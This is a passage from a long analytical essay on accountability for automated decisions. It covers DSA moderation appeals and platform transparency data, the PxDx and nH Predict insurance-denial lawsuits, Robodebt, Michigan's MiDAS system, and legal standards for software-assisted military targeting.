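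If Meta rejects the baker's complaint, Article 21 lets her take it to an independent dispute body that a national regulator has certified, usually at little or no cost. Meta must engage with the body in good faith but doesn't have to follow its decision. She can also go to court at any stage. The Commission can fine the largest platforms up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover for breaking the Act.

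### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Users have contested 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million.

This doesn't mean that platforms get three decisions in ten wrong. People choose whether to appeal, and those who broke no rule are probably more likely to do so. Here are two invented platforms whose reviewers decide every appeal correctly:

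| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Wrongful removals | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Appeals against wrongful removals | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Appeals against correct removals | 19,000 | 45,000 |
| Reversal rate | 34% | 18% |
| Error rate | 5% | 10% |

Platform B makes twice as many mistakes, but its reversal rate is about half as high. Perhaps its notices are so unclear that many people don't realise they have a good case, while others appeal out of habit.

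The reversal rate also depends on how the platform handles appeals. A platform could bring the rate close to zero by running the same model again on each appealed post, so a high rate may partly show that appeals work. To find the error rate, a platform has to re-examine a random sample of its decisions, including decisions to leave posts up.

### Fourteen thousand suspended accounts

Independent dispute bodies handle far fewer cases. Pingen (2026) reports in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* that they reviewed more than 1,800 cases involving major platforms and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved. One of these bodies has since published detailed figures that show a more basic problem.

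Appeals Centre Europe began accepting disputes about suspended accounts in June 2025. By the end of March 2026 it had received more than 14,000, according to its *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026*. Just over 5,000 fell within its scope, which excludes cases such as hacked accounts and impersonation. It was able to review the relevant content and reach a decision in fewer than 150 of the eligible disputes, or less than 3%.

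For each eligible dispute, the Centre asks the platform for the last post that led to the suspension. Platforms rarely send it. The Centre reports several explanations:

- Some platforms say they can't find the content, even when the user has supplied all the details that they agreed would be enough to identify it.
- Some send other material instead, such as the short biography on the user's profile.
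- Some argue that repeatedly sharing content that may break the rules falls outside Article 21. The Centre says this is incorrect.

Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts.

Some of the difficulty may be real. Most of the eligible disputes concerned alleged breaches of account policies, and a ban for running fake accounts might depend on login patterns instead of a post. But the platform would then need to send the login evidence, not a profile biography. A platform that can't find the post behind a suspension would also fail the test of reconstructing an old decision from its files.

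If the content doesn't arrive within 30 days, the Centre may make a default decision in the user's favour. The baker could therefore win her case without anyone independent looking at it, and Meta could still keep her account suspended. The Centre doesn't consistently find out whether platforms follow its decisions. Across all types of dispute, 7,378 of its 10,285 decisions were defaults. Counting them as defeats for the platforms would give an overturn rate of 88%, compared with 59% for the cases it reviewed.

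The Centre overturned about 35% of the suspensions it reviewed. This figure probably can't be extended to the other disputes, because the platforms determined which cases the Centre could examine.

The Centre had much more success with posts that platforms had left up. It reviewed more than 2,100 and disagreed with the platform on 63% of them. If a platform doesn't send such a post, the Centre can sometimes read it through the user's link. Removing a post or suspending an account takes the evidence out of public view, so an independent reviewer depends for it on the platform whose decision is in dispute.

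Getting the evidence doesn't guarantee a remedy either. Three civil society groups obtained more than 1,000 decisions about posts they had reported, mostly for hate speech, but the Centre knows of only a few that platforms implemented.

### Account bans before the Oversight Board

The Oversight Board has more power over Meta, which must implement the Board's rulings on individual cases, according to its *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*. But the Board's charter doesn't let it hear users' appeals against account bans, so the baker can take her suspension only to a body whose decision Meta may ignore.

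In 2026 the Oversight Board ruled on a permanent ban for the first time, after Meta referred a case to it. *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* upheld the ban on an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers, which had posted two images of a female journalist with a bullseye over her face. The Board had no doubt that these were credible threats, but it was seriously concerned that Meta hadn't reviewed them promptly. Meta acted only after the journalist complained to employees she knew, and the Board observed that someone without such contacts would have had no recourse.

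Meta's penalties also left little room for judgment. Meta had restricted the account ten times before the ban, but only by blocking live broadcasts, which many users never make. Instagram has no temporary suspension for breaking the rules, so the next step was a permanent ban. The Board suggested that stopping a user from posting for a set period would be more likely to change their behaviour.

The Board received more than 750 public comments, many from people who didn't understand why Meta had disabled their accounts. Some said Meta had falsely accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material. Many complained that Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. The Board acknowledges that these comments are anecdotal, and people with a grievance are the most likely to comment.

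The Board still concluded from them that an appeal isn't effective if it repeats the same automated process with the same inputs. The baker's bank did this when she appealed against her loan refusal. The Board wants users to be able to give written reasons, and platforms to prioritise human review of borderline cases. Because the case was a pilot, the Board made no formal recommendations to Meta.

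### Two public accounts of the same decisions

Statements of reasons could let outsiders check how platforms moderate without relying on individual complaints. Large platforms must also publish reports with total figures, which now use the same categories as the public database of these statements. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) explains that this should help people find mismatches between the reports and the database.

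Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, found plenty. They compared 630 million statements from eight platforms with the platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025. The two sources should roughly agree on how often each platform acted on its own initiative to enforce its terms:

| Platform | Actions in the EU database | Actions in the platform's report |
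|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| YouTube, excluding advertisements | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |

Meta's totals in the database match its reports fairly well, but its entries on automation don't. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked none of their statements in the database as fully automated. X marked nearly all its statements as involving no automation, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible because X usually acted on the day the content appeared.

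These mismatches needn't be deliberate. Trujillo and colleagues suspect that platforms prepare the two sets of figures separately and interpret terms such as "partially automated" differently. Whatever the cause, a regulator can't rely on the database to show whether a person took part in a decision.

The reports also include performance measures for automated moderation, which are easy to misread. Facebook reported accuracy of 100%, precision of 96% and recall of 52%. The precision figure means that 4 in every 100 items the system identified as violations broke no rule, and the recall figure means that it missed nearly half of all violations. Accuracy can still round to 100% if almost all posts are harmless, because even a system that never removed anything would be right about nearly every post.

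Even complete and consistent statements wouldn't help the baker show that her suspension was wrong. The database holds only metadata, and outsiders can't directly link an entry to a particular post or user.

### Which safeguard failed first

Platforms first stopped using human judgment in the initial review of some content. YouTube was removing videos without human review in 2020, and by 2023 Meta's ranking system was leaving some reported posts unread. The platforms had a reasonable excuse, since no realistic workforce could read everything. At YouTube, people could still correct many of the mistakes on appeal.

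The audit trail's failure became clear later, when outsiders tried to review suspensions. It is now the more serious problem for someone in the baker's position, because another reviewer, even with plenty of time and full authority, couldn't help her without seeing what she is accused of posting.

Legal responsibility has held up best under automation, at least in the EU. Under the DSA, the platform must give reasons and handle complaints, and it can be fined, whether a person or a model made the decision. Platforms in the United States had less legal responsibility to begin with, because federal law and the First Amendment already protected most of their choices about what to remove.

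## Insurance and benefit claims, from sorting to denial

A health insurer has less freedom to deny a claim than an American platform has to remove a post. The platform usually owes the post's author nothing, but the insurer has taken a premium and promised in writing to pay for necessary care. Some insurers also promise in their documents that medical staff will make coverage decisions, and patients are trying to enforce that promise in court.

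A health claim passes through six roles. The insurer takes in bills and requests for approval, sorts out which ones need a closer look, and predicts how much care the patient needs. A doctor reviews whether the care is medically necessary, the insurer issues any denial, and the patient can appeal. The table shows where two systems entered this process. The lawsuits over both are mainly about the medical review.

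| Role | PxDx at Cigna | nH Predict at UnitedHealth |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Bills arrive after treatment | Nursing facilities seek approval before or during a stay |
| Sorting | Software checks the diagnosis against a list for each procedure | Software helps staff choose when to review a stay |
| Predicting need | No software | Software estimates how long the patient will stay |
| Medical review | Doctors reportedly signed denials in batches | The company says doctors decide; patients say the software does |
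| Denial | The patient may owe the bill | The patient leaves or pays for further care |
| Appeal | Cigna reportedly expected few | Independent reviewers hear the first appeal |

### A signature every 1.2 seconds

The health insurer Cigna uses a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", which lists the diagnoses for which it will pay for certain tests and treatments. Cigna pays claims whose codes match the list and sends the others to a company doctor to sign the denial. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

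That comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 50,000 hours at ten minutes a claim. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that doctors could submit 50 denials in ten seconds without opening a patient's file. Cigna estimated in internal documents that about 5% of patients would appeal.

Cigna called the reporting misleading. It said PxDx was simple sorting software, not AI, that it helped doctors get paid faster for common, fairly cheap procedures, and that nobody lost care because the review came after treatment. The last point is true, but the patient could still be left with the bill.

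Cigna's better argument is that a doctor may have little to add. If a test is useless for a given diagnosis, reading the file for ten minutes will rarely change the answer. But that is a reason to let the software decide openly and to defend the list, not to add a doctor's signature, which suggests that a doctor has considered the case.

Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. In March 2025 the judge let part of the case proceed, finding it plausible that Cigna had breached health plans that required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary. The U.S. District Court's *Minute Order* (2026) gave the patients until 15 October to ask to sue as a class and Cigna until 23 December to oppose the request.

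### What nH Predict estimates, and who acts on it

Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). His family paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died. His estate is the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit over nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. The patients in the case had Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run with public money as an alternative to traditional Medicare, the federal health insurance program mainly for people over 65.

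In its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), UnitedHealth Group says the tool estimates how long a patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility, how much therapy and home support she will need, and how likely she is to return to hospital. It also shows where similar patients went next. The plaintiffs say the tool compares her with a database of six million other patients.

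In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the plaintiffs allege that this estimate in effect determined when payment stopped. They cite reporting by the health news site STAT that naviHealth set staff a target of keeping stays within 1% of the days the model projected, and disciplined or dismissed those who deviated. The target presumably applied to averages, since 1% of a 20-day stay is less than five hours. The plaintiffs also allege that staff refused to show patients their nH Predict reports, saying the information was proprietary.

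UnitedHealth Group denies all of this in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026). It says that only doctors deny care, and that its care coordinators, about 2,000 people who are mostly nurses and therapists, may approve a stay but not refuse one. According to the filing, coordinators who can't tell whether further care is necessary refer the case to one of about 122 medical directors, who are licensed physicians and decide without relying on nH Predict.

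Both accounts could be partly true. Even without the power to deny, a coordinator under pressure to match the projection can approve fewer extra days herself and refer more patients to a doctor, who then decides each case honestly.

A model can also affect when payment stops without denying anything, by influencing when a stay is reviewed. UnitedHealth acknowledges that coordinators use nH Predict to help set review dates, though it says the final choice depends on their clinical judgment. If the model projects a 14-day stay, a coordinator might schedule a review for day 13 instead of day 20. The doctor may then correctly find that the patient no longer needs daily skilled care, and payment would stop a week earlier than it otherwise would have.

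The number of doctors doesn't show how carefully they work. If each spent six hours a day on reviews and ten minutes on each case, 122 doctors could decide about 4,400 cases a day. A court would also need to know how many cases they receive and how often they approve a stay beyond the end date the model projected.

### Why the contract claims survived

The plaintiffs sued on seven grounds, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) allowed two to proceed. The order first addressed a procedural obstacle. Medicare patients normally have to finish a four-level appeals process before going to court, and none of the plaintiffs had.

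The judge waived the requirement. At this stage he had to assume the allegations were true, and two of them would make the process futile. The plaintiffs say UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal, and that it paid the few claims that got near the end of the process, which kept those claims from reaching a court. Later payment also can't undo the harm to someone who went without treatment.

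The next obstacle was federal preemption, under which Medicare's standards displace state law on the same subject. Preemption ended the claims for bad faith and unfair insurance practices. To decide them, a court would have had to judge whether the denials, or the use of nH Predict, were reasonable, and federal rules already govern how Medicare Advantage insurers make coverage decisions.

The two contract claims survived because the court can compare UnitedHealth's policy documents with what the company did, without deciding whether any patient needed another week in a nursing home. In those documents, UnitedHealth said that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" on patients' care and didn't mention AI. That August, the U.S. District Court in Louisville's *Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2025) allowed part of a similar case against Humana, which also used nH Predict, to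 proceed.

This is a rather fragile basis for accountability because the claim depends on a sentence that UnitedHealth chose to print. An insurer worried about similar lawsuits could remove such a sentence from next year's policy. Its patients would still have Medicare's appeals process and whatever the regulator chose to enforce, but they probably couldn't bring this claim.

### What UnitedHealth has to hand over

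UnitedHealth wanted to limit the evidence first to whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in the named plaintiffs' own cases. The court refused, and in March 2026 it settled a long dispute over documents. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) requires the company to produce:

- its policies and training for nursing-facility claims since 2017, two years before it started using nH Predict;
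- documents on how the tool works, what its developers wanted it to achieve, and whether they designed it to replace doctors' decisions;
- any savings on post-acute care, the care that follows a hospital stay, that it projected when it bought naviHealth;
- performance, pay and disciplinary records for the coordinators and doctors who make recommendations on this care;
- records of its internal AI Review Board's oversight of nH Predict, and the members' names.

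The order doesn't require the insurer to produce the tool's source code, data, rules or underlying medical guidelines, so an outside expert can't use it to re-run Lokken's case and see what would have changed the estimate. That matters less than usual because the contract claims concern who made the decision, not whether the model was right. Disciplinary records and emails about targets are probably better evidence of who decided than code is.

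UnitedHealth missed the first deadline of 30 March. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*, it blamed the volume of data and the difficulty of collecting records going back nearly nine years. Its patients in nursing homes had far less time to assemble a case.

The latest dispute is about money. In *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs say one measure of their loss is a "price premium", because customers paid for review by medical staff and, if the allegations are true, got something worth less. Under this theory, even a patient whose denial was medically correct lost something, so nobody has to show how often the denials were wrong.

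UnitedHealth wants to use the filed-rate doctrine as a defence. The doctrine generally stops courts from second-guessing prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs objected that the defence came years too late. On 1 September, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) allowed the company to raise it, and the company filed its new answer three days later.

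The case is still far from a verdict. In May, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota set 31 December for the request to sue as a class and December 2027 for trial readiness (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). Those dates may have changed, since the judge asked in September for proposals to extend them, and Georgetown Law lists another scheduling order from 18 September.

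### The 90% figure

News stories and social media posts often say nH Predict has a 90% error rate. The plaintiffs say so too, but they base the figure on an allegation that patients win more than 90% of appeals against denials. They make this allegation "upon information and belief", meaning they believe it but haven't yet proved it. UnitedHealth denies the allegation and says the figure appears to come from the whole Medicare Advantage market.

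Suppose the figure is right. The plaintiffs also say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Here is how much those two numbers reveal about 10,000 denials, next to Potter's figures for all Medicare Advantage insurers' prior authorisation decisions in 2023, when patients appealed about 12% of denials and won over 80% of the appeals:

| | Plaintiffs' figures | All Medicare Advantage, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
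| Denials | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Appealed | 20 | 1,200 |
| Reversed | 18 | 960 |
| Upheld | 2 | 240 |
| Never appealed | 9,980 | 8,800 |
| Lowest possible share of wrong denials | 0.18% | 9.6% |
| Highest possible share | 99.98% | 97.6% |

Even if every appeal reached the right answer, the plaintiffs' figures are compatible with almost any error rate. The unknown is how many of the unappealed denials were wrong. If *a* is the share of denials that patients appeal, *r* the share of appeals they win, and *u* the share of unappealed denials that are wrong, then

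share of all denials that are wrong = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *u*.

With the 2023 figures, the result is 14% if *u* is 5%, and about 54% if *u* is 50%. As with removed posts, the people who appeal probably have stronger cases, so *u* is likely to be smaller than *r*. But someone with dementia and no relatives may have an excellent case and never contest the denial. According to UnitedHealth, patients in nursing facilities receive the detailed explanation of a denial only if they appeal, so many have to decide whether to appeal before seeing it.

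Another problem with the 0.2% figure is that it comes from a study of plans sold to individuals on the public insurance marketplaces, not Medicare Advantage.

An appeal can succeed even if the first decision was careful. The patient's doctor may have sent a missing record, or the insurer may have decided that a small claim wasn't worth fighting. A reversed denial also isn't the same as a wrong prediction. To find the model's error rate, someone would have to compare its projected stays with what patients needed, including patients whose stays the insurer approved.

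The best available check on denials in general comes from the US health department's inspector general, which had experts examine a random sample of 250 prior authorisation requests that large Medicare Advantage insurers had denied in one week of June 2019. About 13% met Medicare's coverage rules and should have been approved. The sample covered all kinds of care and dates from just before UnitedHealth started using nH Predict, so it can't show how well that tool works. But it suggests that an insurer can lose most appeals against its denials even when most of those denials are correct.

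Even 13% is a lot of people. Potter reports 3.2 million denials in 2023. If patients appealed 12% and won 80% of those appeals, insurers reversed about 307,000 denials in one year. That is a good reason for a regulator to investigate, starting with the denials that nobody appealed.

### What the Senate found

In October 2024, a Senate subcommittee published better evidence of a change. Its majority staff found that UnitedHealth denied 10.9% of requests to approve post-acute care in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. The company's 2022 denial rate for skilled nursing facilities was about nine times its 2019 rate. The court relied on this investigation when it ordered UnitedHealth to produce records from before 2019.

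The timing fits the plaintiffs' account, since naviHealth began managing this care for UnitedHealth in July 2019. But naviHealth brought its own staff, procedures and incentives as well as a model, and the denial rate doesn't show how much each contributed. The Senate figures also cover requests made before a stay began. UnitedHealth says its doctors have never relied on nH Predict to deny those requests, and that coordinators stopped using it for any work on them in May 2023. It also says it doesn't use the tool for rehabilitation hospitals or long-term hospitals, though the overall figures include both.

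The figures are strong evidence that UnitedHealth became much stricter, but only weak evidence that nH Predict was the cause. They don't show how many of the additional denials were wrong. The documents from 2017 onwards that the court has ordered, especially those on targets and training, could show what changed.

### Would one second be enough?

Several states have tried to settle by law what UnitedHealth's policy left vague. In 2026 Washington, Alabama, Iowa and Utah joined the states that bar health insurers from using AI as the sole basis for a denial. Other states have gone further. The wording of these laws matters a great deal to an insurer whose doctors sign denials in batches.

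| Rule | What it demands | Would a batch signature after 1.2 seconds comply? |
|---|---|---|
| "Sole basis" laws | AI can't be the only basis for a denial | Arguably, if the signature counts as a second basis |
| Texas, since 2025 | An automated system can't make a denial, even partly | Doubtful if the system chose which claims to deny |
| California, since 2025 | A qualified clinician must consider the patient's history and circumstances | No, if nobody opened the file |
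| Arizona, since July 2026 | A medical director must review each denial individually and use independent judgment | No |
| UnitedHealth's policy wording | Medical staff "make decisions" | Unsettled |

A court could close the gap in the "sole basis" laws by asking what the doctor added. If she saw only the software's result, that result was still the only basis for the denial, whoever signed it. European regulators read "solely" in much the same way, and don't count a token gesture as human involvement. But an insurer will reply that the legislature could have required a minimum review and didn't. Some of these laws have separate rules on who must review a denial, and those may help a patient more than the word "sole".

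Cigna says that PxDx isn't AI, and a law that covers only AI might not apply to a list of matching codes. California's law avoids this problem by covering any "algorithm, or other software tool".

The same test helps with UnitedHealth's contract. If the evidence shows that the company denied coverage from the end date nH Predict produced and no doctor took part, it broke its promise. If a doctor signed the denial without reading the file, the company could say that a physician made the decision, but the plaintiffs would have a good argument that a signature alone doesn't count as a decision. They also have a claim under the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, which stops a party from following a contract's literal terms while depriving the other side of its benefit. If a doctor studied the file and reached her own view, there was probably no breach, even if the model determined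 when she reviewed it.

These rules work only if the insurer records what the doctor opened and for how long, along with the other measures of real review. An insurer that doesn't keep these records could violate Arizona's law every day, and no one outside the company could prove it.

The state laws also leave out many patients. Federal law displaced the Lokken plaintiffs' claims under three states' insurance statutes, and would probably also displace a state ban on AI denials for Medicare Advantage patients. Many large employers pay their workers' medical costs themselves, through plans that federal law generally keeps states from regulating.

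Medicare Advantage patients have to rely on federal rules, which are reasonably clear. In February 2024, the agency that runs Medicare told insurers that they could use software to predict the length of a stay, but couldn't end coverage based on the prediction alone. Insurers must consider the patient's own condition, and a qualified health professional must review a denial on medical grounds. But patients can't easily sue insurers for breaking these rules, so enforcement depends largely on the agency's audits.

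### Paying a vendor from the savings

The same agency is now testing AI-assisted review in traditional Medicare, which has seldom required approval in advance. According to Potter, Medicare Advantage insurers made nearly 50 million advance-approval decisions in 2023, compared with fewer than 400,000 in traditional Medicare. The pilot, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and is due to run until the end of 2031.

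One technology company in each state reviews requests for advance approval of a short list of procedures, such as skin substitutes for wounds, implanted nerve stimulators and some knee surgery for arthritis. Software can help assess a request, but only a licensed clinician can refuse it. Providers can resubmit a refused request as often as they like. They can also skip advance approval, in which case the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

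There is good reason to check these procedures. Medicare's spending on skin substitutes rose from about $250 million in 2019 to more than $10 billion in 2024, and it is hard to believe that patients' wounds explain the increase.

The payment arrangement is the weak point. The companies receive a share of the money that Medicare saves, adjusted for measures of quality. Suppose a company's share is 15%, and it wrongly refuses 100 procedures costing $5,000 each. If patients successfully contest 12 of them, the other 88 still count as savings, and the company earns

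88 × $5,000 × 15% = $66,000

from its mistakes. Audits and quality measures could take that money back, but only if they detect mistakes that nobody appealed. A flat fee for each review would remove this incentive, though a company would then have less reason to look hard for waste.

The pilot's first year hasn't ended, and early savings figures wouldn't show whether it works, because Medicare saves the same amount whether an operation that didn't happen was useless or necessary. To find out, Medicare would need to have independent doctors re-examine a random sample of refusals and to follow what happened to the patients.

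### Robodebt, role by role

Government agencies have also automated demands for the return of benefits they had already paid. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which averaged a year's income across fortnights to find supposed overpayments, is the best-documented example because a royal commission had the power to compel evidence. The welfare agency already used software to compare its records with tax data, and Robodebt changed what happened after the software found a mismatch.

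| Role | Before | Under Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing cases | Officers picked about 20,000 of the riskiest a year | Software started up to 20,000 a week |
| Gathering evidence | An officer could obtain pay records from the employer | The recipient had to find them, sometimes for jobs held years earlier |
| Calculating the debt | An officer compared each fortnight's pay with the benefit | Software averaged the yearly total if the recipient supplied nothing better |
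| Deciding | An officer decided whether there was a debt | The system raised the debt, often with a 10% penalty |
| Explaining | The officer could discuss the file | Early letters left out the compliance team's phone number |
| Hearing appeals | Internal review, then a tribunal | The same, but for far more people |

The most important loss was the employer check in the second row. When an officer phoned an employer and learned that someone had worked only from January to June, the apparent debt often disappeared. The agency shifted this check to the recipient, who had less access to the records and no power to demand them. If evidence was missing, the agency considered itself free to average the recipient's income.

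Several people knew early on that this was probably unlawful. In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the department responsible for welfare policy advised that averaging didn't fit the legislation. The proposal that reached the Cabinet in 2015 nevertheless indicated that no new law was needed. In 2018 an outside law firm sent the department draft advice that averaging alone couldn't establish a debt, and the department never had it finalised.

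A tribunal member, Terry Carney, reached the same conclusion in a series of cases from March 2017. The government didn't appeal. Because the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, the rulings helped the people who brought those cases and almost nobody else. The Lokken plaintiffs similarly allege that UnitedHealth pays the claims that come close to reaching a court. In both situations, an institution can accept losing individual cases as long as no decision affects other claimants.

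The government conceded in the Federal Court in November 2019 that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. By then it had wrongly demanded at least A$1.7 billion from more than 430,000 people and collected about A$750 million of it. In 2023 the royal commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that officials had misled the Cabinet about the need for legislation. It also found that Scott Morrison, the minister who proposed the scheme and later became prime minister, had allowed this by not asking an obvious question. Morrison rejects the finding against him.

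The institution paid much more than any individual. The government refunded the money and agreed in 2020 to pay A$112 million in compensation, then in September 2025 to pay another A$475 million. Both sums come from taxpayers, including the people the government had wrongly pursued. In 2024 the public service commissioner found that 12 current and former officials had between them breached the code of conduct 97 times. Those still employed faced penalties such as fines and demotion, but the commissioner couldn't penalise those who had left. The anti-corruption commission did not make its findings against two people until 2026, about eleven years after the Cabinet approved the scheme.

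Australia could eventually trace responsibility because the 2014 advice, the 2018 draft and the tribunal's rulings still existed. For years, though, the people who held these records had no duty to show them to anyone who could stop the scheme.

### Michigan's fraud software

Michigan's unemployment agency automated accusations of fraud. From October 2013, its MiDAS system looked for discrepancies between what claimants and employers had reported, sent the claimant a questionnaire, and could count a missing reply as evidence of dishonesty. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefit, and the state seized wages and tax refunds to collect it. The agency stopped relying on fully automated fraud findings in 2015. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court held that victims could seek damages from the state, which then settled for $20 million.

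Michigan's figures come from re-examining cases whether or not anyone had appealed, unlike the 90% figure for nH Predict. The agency found that about 85% of roughly 40,000 fraud findings made by software alone were wrong. Of about 22,600 findings in which staff had played some part, 44% were still wrong, or nearly 10,000. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so the gap between the error rates doesn't measure exactly what the staff contributed.

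## Military targeting, from finding targets to approving strikes

An air force can't undo a strike, whereas Michigan's agency could reopen its fraud findings and repay the people it had wrongly accused. The people inside a building the air force plans to hit get no notice, reasons or appeal, so they don't have the two roles through which a bank answers to the baker. They depend on the checks before the strike, and their families depend on an honest investigation afterwards.

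### Eight roles and one screen

Most public accounts of targeting software come from the US war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. American forces have used the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir. The table shows the usual roles in a planned strike. Its last column relies mainly on Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) and Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026).

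| Role | The job | What software does |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and developing targets | Build a file on each site | Combines radar signals, imagery and communications; suggests and ranks targets |
| Checking | Confirm that the site is still military | Can compare old and new images if a reviewer asks |
| Estimating civilian harm | Work out who might be hurt | Models the effects of a blast, as computers did long before Maven |
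| Legal review | Decide whether the attack would be lawful | Can summarise documents |
| Approval | Authorise the strike | Assembles what the commander sees |
| Choosing weapons | Match a weapon and a unit to the target | Proposes both, and the direction of attack |
| Striking | Launch the weapon | Guides some missiles to coordinates that people have set |
| Assessing damage | Judge what the strike did | Reviews damage reports and produces a new target list |

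Maven started in 2017 with one targeting role, searching drone footage for militants' possible hideouts. It now has a part in most targeting roles. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that it had replaced "eight or nine systems" and that commanders could go from identifying a target to acting on it in a single program. Moving a file between those systems must have been slow, but each move probably gave someone another reason to look at it.

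People still do much of the checking. According to Albergotti, fixed targets such as barracks usually come from a list that US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, has compiled over decades. Military lawyers scrutinise the list, and reviewers look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they can use computer vision to check satellite images for changes. In March, AI mostly helped find unknown or moving targets.

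Air defence automated more of the chain much earlier, because an incoming missile leaves little time to think. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an enemy missile, and the battery's crew had very little time to question the classification. Patriot crews could hold fire, but they had little information to help them judge when they should. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the operating procedures were largely automatic and that the army had trained crews to trust the software.

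### What the law asks of the person who decides

The law of armed conflict requires commanders to take precautions, but doesn't require them to be right. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, people who plan or decide on an attack must do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is military. They must choose weapons and tactics that limit civilian harm, and must not attack if the expected harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. They must also call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

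A state can breach that duty without anyone committing a war crime, because a war crime also requires a guilty state of mind. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness, meaning conscious acceptance of a serious risk, could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. The International Criminal Court's statute generally requires intent and knowledge. Carelessness alone isn't enough under either standard. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) explains that a gross failure to verify a target is not itself a war crime but can be evidence that the attacker acted with intent, knowledge or recklessness.

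Command responsibility can make a superior liable for a crime they didn't order. A prosecutor has to show that the superior had effective control over the people who committed the crime, knew or should have known about it, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish it. Courts differ on the knowledge requirement. The Yugoslavia tribunal asked whether the commander already had information that called for further inquiry, while the International Criminal Court's "should have known" test can also cover a commander who failed to seek such information.

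The doctrine applies only if a subordinate has committed a crime. Suppose software puts a school on a target list, and everyone who handles the file honestly believes the building is a barracks. No subordinate has committed a crime, so the superior can't be guilty of failing to prevent one. The officer who approved the strike could still be directly liable, depending on what the officer knew or chose to ignore.

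### When the commander's knowledge comes from a file

Courts judge commanders on the information they had at the time. The rule is associated with Lothar Rendulic, a German general who laid waste to much of northern Norway in 1944 because he wrongly believed that Soviet troops were about to pursue him. An American tribunal acquitted him of the charge over this destruction in 1948 because the situation as it appeared to him could have justified his decision.

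This test is fair to people who must decide with incomplete information, but it is awkward when software has selected that information. A commander who asks an analyst how she knows a building is a barracks may notice her hesitate. On a screen, a site that someone examined last week can look the same as one nobody has examined for ten years, unless the designers chose to display the date. The commander's honest belief then depends partly on a design choice made long before the war.

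The file can also contain something nobody observed. Torpey (2026) reports in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* that a special operations analyst used a chatbot that invented a cargo of nuclear weapon components aboard a Chinese-flagged ship, and that US forces nearly boarded the ship.

A commander may also know a lot about the system's errors and nothing about the error in front of her. Suppose tests have shown that 10% of a system's proposed targets are wrong, and she approves 100 of them without further checks. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 are right is

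0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00003, or 0.003%.

She can be practically certain that some of the attacks she approved were wrongful, yet say of any one of them that it was probably lawful. A criminal court normally considers attacks one at a time, so it would have to decide whether a one-in-ten risk was serious enough to count as recklessness. That risk would be very hard to defend if another check was possible. A risk of one in ten thousand would be much easier to defend, and might be lower than analysts could achieve unaided.

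An armed force that never measures its error rate therefore gives its commanders a better excuse. The duty to take precautions should include measuring that rate. The Asser Institute similarly argues that failing to configure a targeting system to use recent information would itself breach the duty.

### The allegations about Lavender

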